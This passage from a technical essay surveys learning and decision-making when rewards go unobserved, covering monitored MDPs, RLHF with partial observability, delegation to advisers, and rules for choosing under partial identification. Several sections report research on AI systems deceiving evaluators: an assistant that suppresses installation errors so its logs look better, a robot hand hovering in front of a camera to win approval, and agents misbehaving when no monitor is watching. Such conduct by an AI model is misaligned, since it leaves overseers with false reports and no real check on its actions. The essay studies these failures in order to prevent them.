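Charging a fixed penalty for each request assumes that feedback is always available, but sensors break and supervisors go home. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) treat whatever reports the reward as a separate process, the monitor. It has its own states, actions for the agent to take, and rewards, which are usually negative. At each step the agent sees the states of the environment and the monitor, and acts on both. The monitor then reports either a reward or nothing. The agent aims to maximise the sum of the environment and monitor rewards, including those it never sees.

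This separation means the monitor affects what the agent sees but not how good the outcome is. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, the spill is as bad as if the owner were watching. A robot that treats an unobserved reward as 0 would learn to spill water only when nobody is home.

Parisi and colleagues illustrate the mistake with three places, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B earns −10 in one direction and +2 in the other, and a round trip between B and C earns −1 and +1. The agent can ask to see each reward without penalty. If it asks only when the reward is positive and counts unseen rewards as 0, the first trip appears to earn 2 and the second 1, but the true totals are −8 and 0.

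They then compare five ways of treating blanks on a three-by-three grid. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and each monitored step carries a penalty of 0.2. The second version of the task adds cells with a hidden penalty of 10. In the third version, instead of asking, the agent has to press a button in one corner to switch the monitor on or off. Each method learned for 10,000 steps per run, and its final policy was the same in all 100 runs.

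| Treatment of a blank | Simple grid | With penalties | With button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | fails | fails | fails |
| Skip the update | fails | fails | fails |
| Value the environment and the monitor separately, maximise the sum | optimal | optimal | fails |
| Value them separately, put the environment first | optimal | optimal | fails |
| Fill in the average reward seen earlier for that state and action | optimal | optimal | optimal |

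The agent that treated unobserved rewards as 0 walked straight across the penalty cells with the monitor off. The agent that skipped updates when the reward was unobserved learned only from monitored steps, so it never stopped using the monitor, which reduced its reward. In the version with the button, the agent that prioritized the environment over the monitor never switched the monitor off, because pressing the button did not help it reach the goal.

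The last method works because its record of rewards depends only on the environment, so the agent can use what it learned under supervision when nobody is watching. Parisi and colleagues prove that it converges to an optimal policy under three conditions: the agent can get from every joint state to every other (which rules out traps), it can eventually see every reward, and the monitor never reports a false one. The method learns more slowly than an agent that always sees its rewards, which learned up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

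*Beyond Optimism* (2024) examines how such an agent should explore. If a button controls the monitor, the agent must first press the button, a suboptimal action, even if many other rewards are always visible. An agent that only tries actions that might be best may never press it.

### Rewards that the monitor never shows

Some rewards may stay blank whatever the agent does. The agent then can't distinguish between reward functions that differ only in those rewards. A monitored problem is solvable if one policy is optimal for all the reward functions the agent can't tell apart, and unsolvable otherwise. The literature calls an unsolvable problem hopeless if every policy is optimal for at least one of those functions. A monitor that always returns a blank makes a problem hopeless, since all rewards might be equal, which would make every policy optimal.

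*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) states that a single reward that can never be seen makes a problem unsolvable. By the definition above, this is too strong, because some hidden rewards are harmless. As in the donor's examples of the drought and the burned nets, a hidden reward is harmless if the agent receives it whatever action it takes, or if no possible value of the reward would make the action worth taking.

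Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm begins with a standard method of exploration, which adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward. The bonus shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has observed that reward. If a reward never appears, $N$ stays at zero and the agent keeps returning to look for it. They therefore assign the lowest possible reward to any action whose reward the agent has not yet seen. But this alone would discourage the agent from looking for rewards that are visible only occasionally, so in some episodes it ignores its task and tries only to observe rewards it has not yet seen.

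In those episodes, the agent needs a rule for when to give up on a blank. After $n$ failed attempts, it assumes the chance of seeing the reward is at most $1-e^{-\beta/n}$, where $\beta$ sets the confidence level of this bound. With $\beta=3$, the bound is 26% after 10 attempts and 3% after 100, so the agent has less and less reason to investigate the blank.

With high probability, the number of steps on which the policy falls short of the worst-case optimum by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most of order

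$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of joint states and actions, $H$ is the length of an episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. A monitor that works 5% of the time makes the bound 20 times larger than one that always works. The comparison is with the best policy for an agent that assumes the worst about everything it can't see. If an unseen door hides either a snake or a treasure, this agent settles for the gold bars it can see, and the theorem counts that as success even if the treasure is there.

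In one test, the agent had to reach a treasure chest with a reward of 1 while avoiding a snake and several cells whose rewards were permanently hidden. The new algorithm found the worst-case optimal policy even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time. The method from *Beyond Optimism* kept walking through the cells with hidden rewards. This test favours pessimism, because the hidden rewards were −10, the lowest possible value. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the older method would eventually learn to avoid such cells if its initial estimates were pessimistic. On 48 benchmark problems, the new algorithm did clearly better on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

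An agent can instead guess a hidden reward from similar cases. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, train a simulated robot to water eight plants in a room where it sees its rewards only in the left half. A neural network learns to predict the reward from what the robot sees, and the robot waters the plants on the right nearly as well as those on the left. This problem is unsolvable by the definition, since watering might be harmful on the right. The robot succeeds because the network predicts similar rewards for plants that look alike, which is correct in this room.

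When the researchers put cacti in the right half, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants, because it never saw the penalty for doing so. In another test, the robot could see the rewards for ordinary plants and cacti, but the unmonitored half also contained unfamiliar plants. The researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points and chose policies that did well under the more pessimistic models. The original policy watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode, and the cautious policies watered it about a fifth as often. They watered the ordinary plants slightly more. The researchers compared only how often the robot watered each plant, so the results show that the new policies were more cautious but not that they earned a higher reward.

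Hidden rewards are much easier to handle if someone reveals them before the learner has to produce a policy. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026), the learner explores for a set number of episodes without seeing any reward. It then receives the reward function and must produce a nearly optimal policy. Reward lost during exploration doesn't count against the learner, so it only has to learn how its actions change the world.

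### Learning what a person knows

A person can tell an agent about a reward that no instrument could measure. Kosoy has proposed a standard called subjective learnability for an AI system that acts for a user. It measures regret against an agent that has all of the user's knowledge and nothing more, instead of one that knows the true environment. If $\zeta$ is the user's prior over hypotheses, one way to write it is

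$$\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\zeta}\bigl[V_\mu(\pi,\gamma)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\zeta}\bigl[V_\mu(\pi_{\text{AI}},\gamma)\bigr]$$

The user may think of the world as a POMDP whose rewards depend on states that nobody observes. The system can still learn this reward function, because the user knows it and can communicate it.

Suppose that in Kosoy's POMDP with the blank observation, the user gives $T_+$ a probability of 0.8 and $\gamma=0.9$. An agent with the user's knowledge always takes $a_+$ and expects a discounted utility of 7.7. An assistant that doesn't know which hypothesis the user favours might always take $a_-$, which is worth 2.3 by the user's beliefs. If it asks the user during the first step and gets a clear answer before the second, it loses at most $0.9\times(0.8-0.2)=0.54$. The average loss goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the problem is subjectively learnable.

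The assistant has learned what the user believes, but neither has learned which hypothesis is true. Low subjective regret therefore means the assistant serves the user as well as the user's knowledge allows.

Kosoy offers this as a sketch, not a theorem. The assistant and the user would also need a safe way to communicate, since a system that searches for the most effective message might find one that manipulates the user. Kosoy suggests annotating messages in natural language and choosing them by quantilization, which means picking at random from the better-scoring part of a range of ordinary messages instead of searching for the highest score.

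### Advice about traps

Asking for the reward doesn't help an agent that has already made a fatal mistake. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that theorists who don't assume such mistakes are impossible often divide learning into episodes, so that the agent can start again after a disaster. The paper instead lets the agent hand individual decisions to an adviser, and proves a regret bound for finitely many possible environments, each a finite-state Markov decision process.

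In the Heaven and Hell example, an agent with equal priors and $\gamma=0.9$ has a regret of 4.5 whichever action it takes. Suppose it can pay a fee of 1 to have an adviser, who knows the right action, take the first step for it. It then reaches Heaven, and its regret is just the fee. Averaged over the agent's lifetime, this regret is 0.1 at $\gamma=0.9$ and goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

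The agent also learns from the adviser's choices. If the adviser reliably avoids traps and takes a certain action, the agent can conclude that the action is safe in that situation and take it without asking next time. It can therefore delegate less as it learns. But the guarantee depends on the adviser knowing about the traps.

### An evaluator who sees only part

People who give feedback often can't see everything either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is widely used to train language models, people compare pairs of behaviours. A program fits a reward function to their choices, and training favours behaviour that scores well under it. If people see the whole of each behaviour and tend to choose the one with the higher return (its total reward), then unlimited comparisons determine the return up to an additive constant, which is enough to identify the best policy.

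Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, ask what happens if the evaluator sees only a log. The evaluator forms a belief $B(s'\mid o)$ about which sequence of events $s'$ lies behind the log $o$, and judges the log by its expected return. If sequence $s$ produces the log $o(s)$, standard RLHF ends up maximising

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\bigl(s'\mid o(s)\bigr)\,G(s')$$

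instead of the true return $G(s)$.

In their example, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can then stop, or try to install a further package called CUDA. Success is worth 10 and failure −5. The assistant can also run the installation with error messages suppressed, in which case a failure leaves no trace in the log and is worth −6. When the log ends after the driver, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure. Let $p$ be the chance that the installation succeeds, and $q$ the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure after seeing such a log. The expected returns are:

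| After the driver | True return ($p=0.5$) | Apparent return ($p=0.5$, $q=0.5$) | True return ($p=0.1$) | Apparent return ($p=0.1$, $q=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With $p=0.5$, the assistant should install and show any errors, but it hides them because that looks better to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The learned policy scores higher than the best policy by making the evaluator overestimate its return by more. With $p=0.1$ and a suspicious evaluator, the assistant should stop, but it attempts the installation with errors showing because stopping looks too much like a hidden failure. This is overjustification, in which a policy gives up true return so that the evaluator underestimates it less. They prove that if the events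 fully determine the log, a policy that is optimal under RLHF but not truly optimal must show at least one of these faults, compared with a truly optimal policy that is not optimal under RLHF.

Hiding errors looks better than showing them whenever $q$ is below 5/6. If a hidden failure is worse than a visible one by $r$ instead of 1, the threshold is $5/(5+r)$. In simulations with a synthetic evaluator, the trained policy switched exactly at this threshold.

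The apparent return resembles the conditional expectation that could replace a hidden reward without changing any policy's expected utility. That replacement works because the expectation accounts for the policy that produced the observations, but the evaluator here applies the same belief whichever policy produced the log. Lang and colleagues show that the discrepancy disappears if the evaluator knows the policy and the environment exactly and reasons perfectly. In practice, evaluators don't know the policy because training is still changing it.

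### What comparisons leave undetermined

A training program that has the evaluator's exact belief after each log can correct for that belief, but may still be unable to recover the true return. The evaluator makes the same choices under two return functions if their expected values differ by the same constant for every log. Lang and colleagues call the remaining freedom in the return function the ambiguity, $\ker B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma$. It is the set of changes to the return that some reward function on states could produce and that average to zero under the evaluator's belief after every log.

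In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose both kinds of success are worth 10, and the evaluator thinks they are equally likely. If the success with errors suppressed were worth 30 and the ordinary success −10, the average would still be 10 and the evaluator would make the same choices. But with $p=0.5$, hiding errors would be worth 13 and showing them −6.5. No number of comparisons can rule out these alternative values, just as the donor couldn't learn from any receipt which region uses its nets.

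The ambiguity can also vanish even when the evaluator can't see everything. In a second example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and can then add a package called NumPy. If NumPy installs successfully and quietly, the log is the same as if the assistant had stopped after Python. But the evaluator can recognise runs that stop immediately, fail immediately, or fail after installing Python. Rewards add up over the steps, so the values of these three runs determine the value of stopping after Python. The evaluator's score for the unclear log is a known average of that value and the value of a quiet success, so the program can solve for the value of a quiet success.

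In four small tests, standard RLHF never found the optimal policy, while a version given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Two of these successes were in the NumPy example, where the theory predicts them. Lang and colleagues attribute the third to luck, since ambiguity remained. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return.

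The ambiguity comes from asking the evaluator to compare logs. If the evaluator could instead compare full descriptions, such as "the installation succeeded with errors suppressed" and "it succeeded with errors showing", the answers would distinguish the two values. Subjective learnability relies on questions of this kind. They require descriptions that the evaluator can understand, and the answers don't reveal which of the described events took place.

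Real systems have produced similar failures. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes got approval for hovering between the ball and the camera, because evaluators watching the video thought it had succeeded. They also cite 2024 experiments in which language models misled people who had little time or expertise to check answers and computer programs, and those people overrated the models' performance.

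Lang and Forré replace beliefs about whole sequences of events, which nobody could write down for a realistic task, with beliefs about a few features that matter to the evaluator. The evaluator's score is the sum of each feature's believed strength times its value. For example, the features might be "the software works" and "errors were suppressed", worth 10 and −1. If every successful log gives the evaluator beliefs $(1,½)$ and every other log gives $(0,0)$, the scores are 9.5 and 0. Values of 0 and 19 would give the same scores, but the score for one more log, which the evaluator reads as $(1,0)$, would determine both values. In general, the ambiguity disappears if weighted sums of the evaluator's beliefs can reproduce every combination of features that can occur.

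The program can work without the evaluator's own list of features by using a richer one, provided that a linear translation maps the richer list to the evaluator's features and matches the evaluator's beliefs about every observation. If the richer model also leaves no ambiguity, the program can use it to infer the correct return. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might supply such a list, but they haven't tested this. A richer list makes it more likely that a translation exists, but it also has more values to determine, so the evaluator's feedback must cover more combinations of features.

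## Deciding on beliefs that evidence does not change

Sometimes the donor can neither buy a report nor ask someone who knows, and must decide where to send her nets using a belief that her observations cannot correct. Economists have studied this problem for decades because their data often do not determine the quantity that matters for policy.

### What updating changes

Suppose that everything the donor doesn't know has two parts. One part, $\phi$, fixes the probabilities of everything she can observe, and the other, $\psi$, fixes her utility. Once $\phi$ is given, her data $D$ carry no further information about $\psi$, so $p(\psi\mid\phi,D)=p(\psi\mid\phi)$ and

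$$p(\psi\mid D)=\sum_{\phi}p(\psi\mid\phi)\,p(\phi\mid D)$$

Her posterior for $\psi$ is her prior for $\psi$ given $\phi$, averaged over her posterior for $\phi$. Evidence can change the weights in this average, but not the conditional probabilities being averaged.

For example, the donor can find out whether a consignment of nets reached the villages, but not whether families use the nets. She gives delivery a probability of 0.5 and thinks a delivered net has a 0.7 chance of being in use. An undelivered net cannot be used, so her initial probability of use is 0.35. A second donor agrees about delivery but thinks a delivered net has only a 0.2 chance of being in use. Both then hear from villagers, each of whom independently has an 80% chance of being right about delivery.

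| Evidence | Belief in delivery | First donor's belief in use | Second donor's belief in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| One villager confirms delivery | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Two confirm it | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Three confirm it | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Delivery is certain | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The beliefs then stay at 0.7 and 0.2 however many more villagers call. The two donors have seen the same evidence and agree about everything it bears on, yet the gap between their beliefs that the nets are used has doubled from 0.25 to 0.5. The evidence can also change what they do. If each could instead give to an established programme whose nets have a 50% chance of use, the first donor would prefer that programme at the start but not after one call, while the second would always prefer it.

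In *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, Poirier (1998) explains that a Bayesian can always analyse a nonidentified model if her prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to 1. For some quantities, however, the posterior will be identical to the prior. Here that quantity is the rate of use among delivered nets. If the prior is improper, such as one spread evenly over an infinite range, the posterior may be improper too.

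The prior can also link the two parts. Suppose the first donor thinks that families use 90% of the nets from a well-run programme and 50% of those from a badly run one, and that the two kinds of programme are equally likely. If prompt deliveries convince her that the programme is well run, her estimate of the rate of use rises from 70% to 90%. But the link came from her prior, and delivery records cannot show whether it is right.

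### Beliefs that the agent never tests

Some beliefs stay the same because the agent's policy leads it to avoid an available test. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines such a situation for games. Each player's strategy is a best response to his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when everyone plays these strategies. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently, but no player ever sees anything that contradicts them.

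Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, give an example in which a policy maker chooses high or low inflation. She values low unemployment at 2, low inflation at 1, and high levels of either at 0. Unemployment will be low whatever she does, but she believes low inflation would raise it.

| Policy | Payoff she expects | Payoff she would get |
|---|---|---|
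| High inflation | 2 | 2 |
| Low inflation | 1 | 3 |

She chooses high inflation, sees low unemployment just as she predicted, and loses 1 every period. She would discover the opposite mistake more readily, because if she wrongly believed that a bad policy was good, she would adopt it and see results that contradicted her belief.

How long a policy maker's mistake lasts depends on how patient she is and how firmly she holds her belief. Fudenberg and Levine simulate a Bayesian policy maker who chooses between a familiar policy with a payoff of 0 and an untried one with a payoff of 1 or −1. She experiments whenever that maximises her expected discounted payoff. The untried policy is actually better, but her prior puts its average payoff below zero.

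| Discount factor | Average payoff under her prior | True average payoff | Share of the possible gain she obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 51% |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 97% |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |

In the first and last rows, she never tries the new policy. In the other two, she tries it and either learns that it is better or gives it up permanently after a few unlucky results. Blume and Easley report a related theorem for a choice between two hypotheses. If the action that is best in the short run gives no evidence about which hypothesis is true, an impatient Bayesian's optimal plan may be to take that action forever and never learn. A sufficiently patient one learns the truth, provided that the information is valuable to her.

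Accidental tests don't always correct a false belief. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, an international agency decides whether two countries should grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, and all the investment goes to the other. In the data, countries that refuse have a welfare of 0, and countries that grant monopolies have a welfare of 3 or more. If both countries refused, investors would have nowhere else to go and welfare would be 4 in each. The agency has no evidence of this because it has only seen one country refuse at a time.

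Laboratory experiments suggest that these losses can be large. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Responders who reject a low offer know what they are giving up. Proposers often lose money without knowing it, because they could discover a better offer only by trying it. Fudenberg and Levine report that proposers lost three to five times as much this way as responders knowingly lost by rejecting offers. But the subjects played only about ten times, which left them little reason to experiment.

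### What remains after the evidence

Evidence often rules out some answers to a question without showing which of the rest is correct. Suppose field workers visit 1,000 households that received nets from a new programme. They find that 300 use their net and 100 don't, but nobody comes to the door at the other 600. Leaving sampling error aside, the rate of use is at least 0.3, if none of those 600 households use their nets, and at most 0.9, if all of them do. Economists call such a rate partially identified. Visiting another 100,000 households in the same way would give more precise estimates of the two bounds, but wouldn't close the gap between them.

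Bayesian and conventional intervals differ in how much of this remainder they include. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) compares them using a large-sample approximation of the posterior. If the donor spreads her prior evenly from 0.3 to 0.9, the middle 90% of her posterior runs from 0.33 to 0.87, however much data she has. This interval leaves out the ends of the range only because of her prior. A conventional confidence interval must cover the truth with a set frequency wherever the truth lies, so it has to include the whole range from 0.3 to 0.9.

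### Four rules for one choice

The donor must now divide her nets between this programme and the established one, where she knows that families use half of the nets. Let $x$ be the unknown rate of use in the new programme and $a$ the share of nets she sends there. Her average utility per net is $ax+0.5(1-a)$.

An expected-utility maximiser needs a prior for $x$. If her prior is uniform from 0.3 to 0.9, its mean is 0.6, and she sends everything to the new programme. A maximin decision-maker picks the option with the best worst case. The worst case is 0.3 for the new programme and 0.5 for the established one, so she sends everything to the established one.

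Minimax regret minimises the most she could lose by not having known $x$. If $x$ is 0.9, each net in the established programme loses 0.4, for a regret of $0.4(1-a)$. If $x$ is 0.3, each net in the new one loses 0.2, for a regret of $0.2a$. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $a=2/3$, where both are 0.133. In general, if the new option's advantage lies between a negative number $L$ and a positive number $U$, the rule is

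$$a=\frac{U}{U-L},\qquad\text{largest regret}=\frac{-UL}{U-L}$$

The economist Charles Manski derived this share in 2007. Across a million nets, the donor's regret could reach 133,000. If she had only one net to give, she would have to choose at random, with a ⅔ chance of giving it to the new programme.

The fourth rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, scores an option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. With weight $\alpha$ on the best case, the new programme scores $0.9\alpha+0.3(1-\alpha)$, which exceeds 0.5 when $\alpha$ is above ⅓.

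| Rule | Share to the new programme | Utility if $x=0.3$ | Utility if $x=0.9$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, uniform prior | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Minimax regret | ⅔ | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Hurwicz, $\alpha=$ ½ | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

#### The prior

Which prior counts as uniform depends on how one describes the unknown, so a uniform prior is not neutral. The donor could equally well consider the number of nets she must send for each one that gets used, $1/x$, which lies between 1.11 and 3.33. If she spreads her prior evenly over that range, the expected value of $x$ is $\ln 3/2.22=0.494$, and she should choose the established programme instead. The difference between two such priors would fade with ordinary data, but here it is permanent.

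A Bayesian can reply that the prior should express her knowledge rather than ignorance. Of the households that answered the door, 75% were using their nets. Her estimate for the new programme is 0.75 if she has reason to think that the absent households are similar, and much lower if she suspects that they were away because they had moved and left their nets behind. Others can examine and dispute these judgements, even though the survey can't settle them.

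#### Maximin

Under maximin, the new programme's best case doesn't matter, so raising it from 0.9 to 1 would not change the donor's choice. The rule becomes more extreme when she uses it to choose a plan before seeing the survey. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) prove that under a mild condition, a donor who uses maximin will keep the status quo whatever the data show. The condition holds if the value of the status quo is known and the new policy might be worse. Any plan that adopts the new programme after a favourable survey will sometimes adopt it by mistake because of sampling error, so the plan's worst case is below the 0.5 that the donor could have had for certain. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye trace this complaint of "ultrapessimism" to Savage in 1951.

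Maximin can also prevent a person from ever testing a belief. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) describes a player who can take a safe payoff, such as 1.25, or play one of two guessing games against a stranger. The low-stakes game pays 2 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one, and the high-stakes game pays 4 or 0. An expected-utility maximiser always prefers the high-stakes game, because guessing the side he thinks likelier has an expected payoff of at least 2. A player who maximises his worst case compares 1.25 with 1 and 0, takes the safe payoff, and never learns how strangers play. (The argument excludes guessing by coin toss, which would guarantee him an average of 2 in the high-stakes game.) The paper proves that, if players observe their own payoffs, the set of self-confirming equilibria grows as they become more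 averse to unknown probabilities.

In defence of maximin, it is pessimistic only about the possibilities it considers. Suppose the donor is confident that absent households use their nets at least half as often as the others. Then at least 37.5% of the 600 absent households use their nets, which raises the lower bound to 0.525, and maximin chooses the new programme. She may also want a guarantee if results below 0.5 would be disastrous rather than just disappointing.

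#### Minimax regret

Minimax regret can make the choice between two options depend on a third that the agent doesn't use. Suppose the donor learns of a third programme whose rate of use is $0.9-x$, so that it does well where the new one does badly. If $x$ is 0.3, the best available rate is now 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the regret is 0.3 for a net sent to the new programme and 0.1 for a net sent to the established one. The rule now divides her nets equally between the new and established programmes, with a largest regret of 0.2. She sends nothing to the third programme, but adding it as an option has reduced the new programme's share from ⅔ to ½.

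Someone who wants to rank options on their own merits will find this unacceptable, but an agent who cares about missed opportunities has a reason to respond to the third programme. Regret compares a choice with the other available options, and when the third programme is one of them, an agent who is wrong about a low $x$ misses out on more.

#### The Hurwicz rule

The obvious difficulty with Hurwicz's rule is that no data bear on the choice of $\alpha$. In the donor's choice, an $\alpha$ of ½ has the same effect as a prior with a mean of 0.6. The essay *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* raises the deeper objection that the rule ignores everything between the best and worst cases.

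With three possible explanations for the absent households, one programme might have rates of use of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, and another 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. The second programme is never worse and is much better under the second explanation, but the rule gives both the same score. This follows from Hurwicz's axioms. By one axiom, it doesn't matter which case has which utility, so (0.3, 0.9, 0.9) is as good as (0.9, 0.9, 0.3). By another, two cases can be merged if each option has the same utility in both. Merging the first two cases turns (0.3, 0.3, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) into (0.3, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.3), which are equally good by the first axiom. The two programmes are therefore equally good under the axioms, which contradicts the plausible requirement that an option that is never worse and sometimes better is preferable.

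One reader of the essay replied that this is to be expected. Without probabilities, there is no principled way to weight the middle cases, and their number depends only on how finely one divides the possibilities. For example, the donor could split any of her three explanations into ten.

### When the bounds are estimates

In practice the donor's data also have sampling error, so she needs a rule for turning them into a decision. A common minimum standard is admissibility. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that with normally distributed data and partial identification, every rule is admissible, including one that adopts a programme only when the survey results look bad.

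The proof uses distributions of the data under which the new programme could be either better or worse than the old one. A rule that never did worse than the original would have to adopt the programme exactly as often as the original under each of those distributions. With normal data, two rules that adopt the programme equally often under all of them are the same rule. If the data did identify the programme's advantage, only rules that adopt it when the estimated advantage exceeds a fixed threshold would be undominated.

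Minimax regret narrows the choice, but not always to one rule. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, consider a simple case in which an estimate $Y$ has a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the programme's true advantage is within a known distance $k$ of the quantity that $Y$ estimates. If $k$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about $1.25\sigma$, the rule is to adopt the programme when $Y$ is at least zero. For a larger $k$, infinitely many rules minimise worst-case regret, and every reasonably regular one sometimes requires dividing the population or choosing at random.

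The donor's interval runs from −0.2 to 0.4 around a centre of 0.1, so $k$ is 0.3. If her standard error is above about 0.24, she shouldn't hedge at all. The noise in the survey already makes her choice unpredictable enough. With a standard error of 0.1, she should hedge, and two of the optimal rules are

$$a=\Phi\!\left(\frac{Y}{\sqrt{2k^2/\pi-\sigma^2}}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad a=\frac{Y+\rho}{2\rho}\ \text{ for } -\rho\le Y\le\rho$$

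where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ is about 0.299. Outside its range, the second rule gives all the nets to one programme.

| Estimate $Y$ | Estimated bounds on the advantage | Share by the smooth rule | Share by the linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 68% | 67% |
| 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.5 | 82% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 97% | 100% |

Under both rules, expected regret is at most 0.15 per net. But in the last row, the smooth rule withholds 3% of the nets from a programme whose estimated advantage is positive throughout. A donor can easily divide her nets, but a government may be unwilling to apply a policy to a random part of the population. In their 2023 paper, Montiel Olea and colleagues therefore recommend the linear rule. Among optimal rules that rise smoothly and symmetrically with the data, it randomises over the narrowest range of estimates.

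Real data are rarely exactly normal, and the usual large-sample approximation doesn't help because, if the sample grows while $k$ stays fixed, sampling error disappears and too many rules tie for the best worst case. The 2026 paper instead lets $k$ shrink at the same rate as the sampling error and focuses on the hardest case, in which the bounds extend equally far on either side of zero. The formulas for normal data then hold approximately for many other kinds of data. When the sample is so large that only the width of the interval matters, Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend putting the estimated bounds into Manski's formula.

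They also discuss a compromise by Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, who take the worst case over what the data can't determine and a Bayesian average over the rest. The donor would use her posterior for delivery but guard against the worst case among the rates of use consistent with it. Her prior would then influence only questions on which evidence can eventually outweigh it.

### Missing probability in a universal prior

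The same choice between a probability and a worst case arises for an agent that begins with almost no assumptions. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, in 2000. Its universal prior mixes the predictions of every program that might describe its environment, giving simpler programs more weight. Some programs eventually stop producing predictions, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The agent's probabilities for its next observation may therefore add up to less than 1.

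The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, proves that an agent with missing probability behaves as if it could enter a state with zero reward forever, even though the model doesn't include that zero. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Wyeth and Hutter, proposes interpreting the missing probability as the agent's ignorance of what comes next. They represent the agent's belief by a credal set, a convex set of probability distributions, which contains every way of assigning the missing probability to possible futures. They value a policy by its worst case over this set, which is a maximin rule.

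One of their examples shows how much the interpretation matters. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 a reward of 2, but half of the probability goes missing each time the agent takes action 2. Successive rewards have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth $2(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots)=\tfrac23$. If it means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, since no lower reward exists here. The value $v$ then satisfies

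$$v=\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac12 v\right)$$

which gives 4/3. A third approach, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on universal prediction, ignores the programs that have stopped and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

| Treatment of missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | ⅔ |
| Ignorance, with the worst possible future | 1 | 4/3 |
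| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |

The agent should avoid action 2 under the first treatment and take it under the other two. If a reward of zero were possible, the worst future would be zero reward forever, so ignorance would have the same value as death.

The death interpretation also depends on where the scale of rewards has its zero. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. Death is still worth 0, which is now better than either reward, so action 2 is worth −⅓ and action 1 is worth −2. The worst-case values both fall by 3, to −5/3 for action 2 and −2 for action 1, so their ranking doesn't change. In Savage's theory the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so an agent that uses the death interpretation needs some other reason for its choice of zero.

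The agent can't learn from experience which interpretation is right, because it receives observations only while it is alive. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the chance of death. For suitable nonnegative utilities, an algorithm can approximate the worst-case value from below, which is a technical advantage. But they concede that ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism, and suggest that a philosophically justified way of rescaling the probabilities might be better.

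## What learnability demands of a decision theory

Even a belief that no evidence will revise should have a form that learning could produce. Kosoy judges decision theories by this requirement. A decision theory determines which action is rational given an agent's beliefs, so an agent can follow the theory only if it could have acquired the kind of beliefs the theory requires.

### What each theory asks the agent to believe

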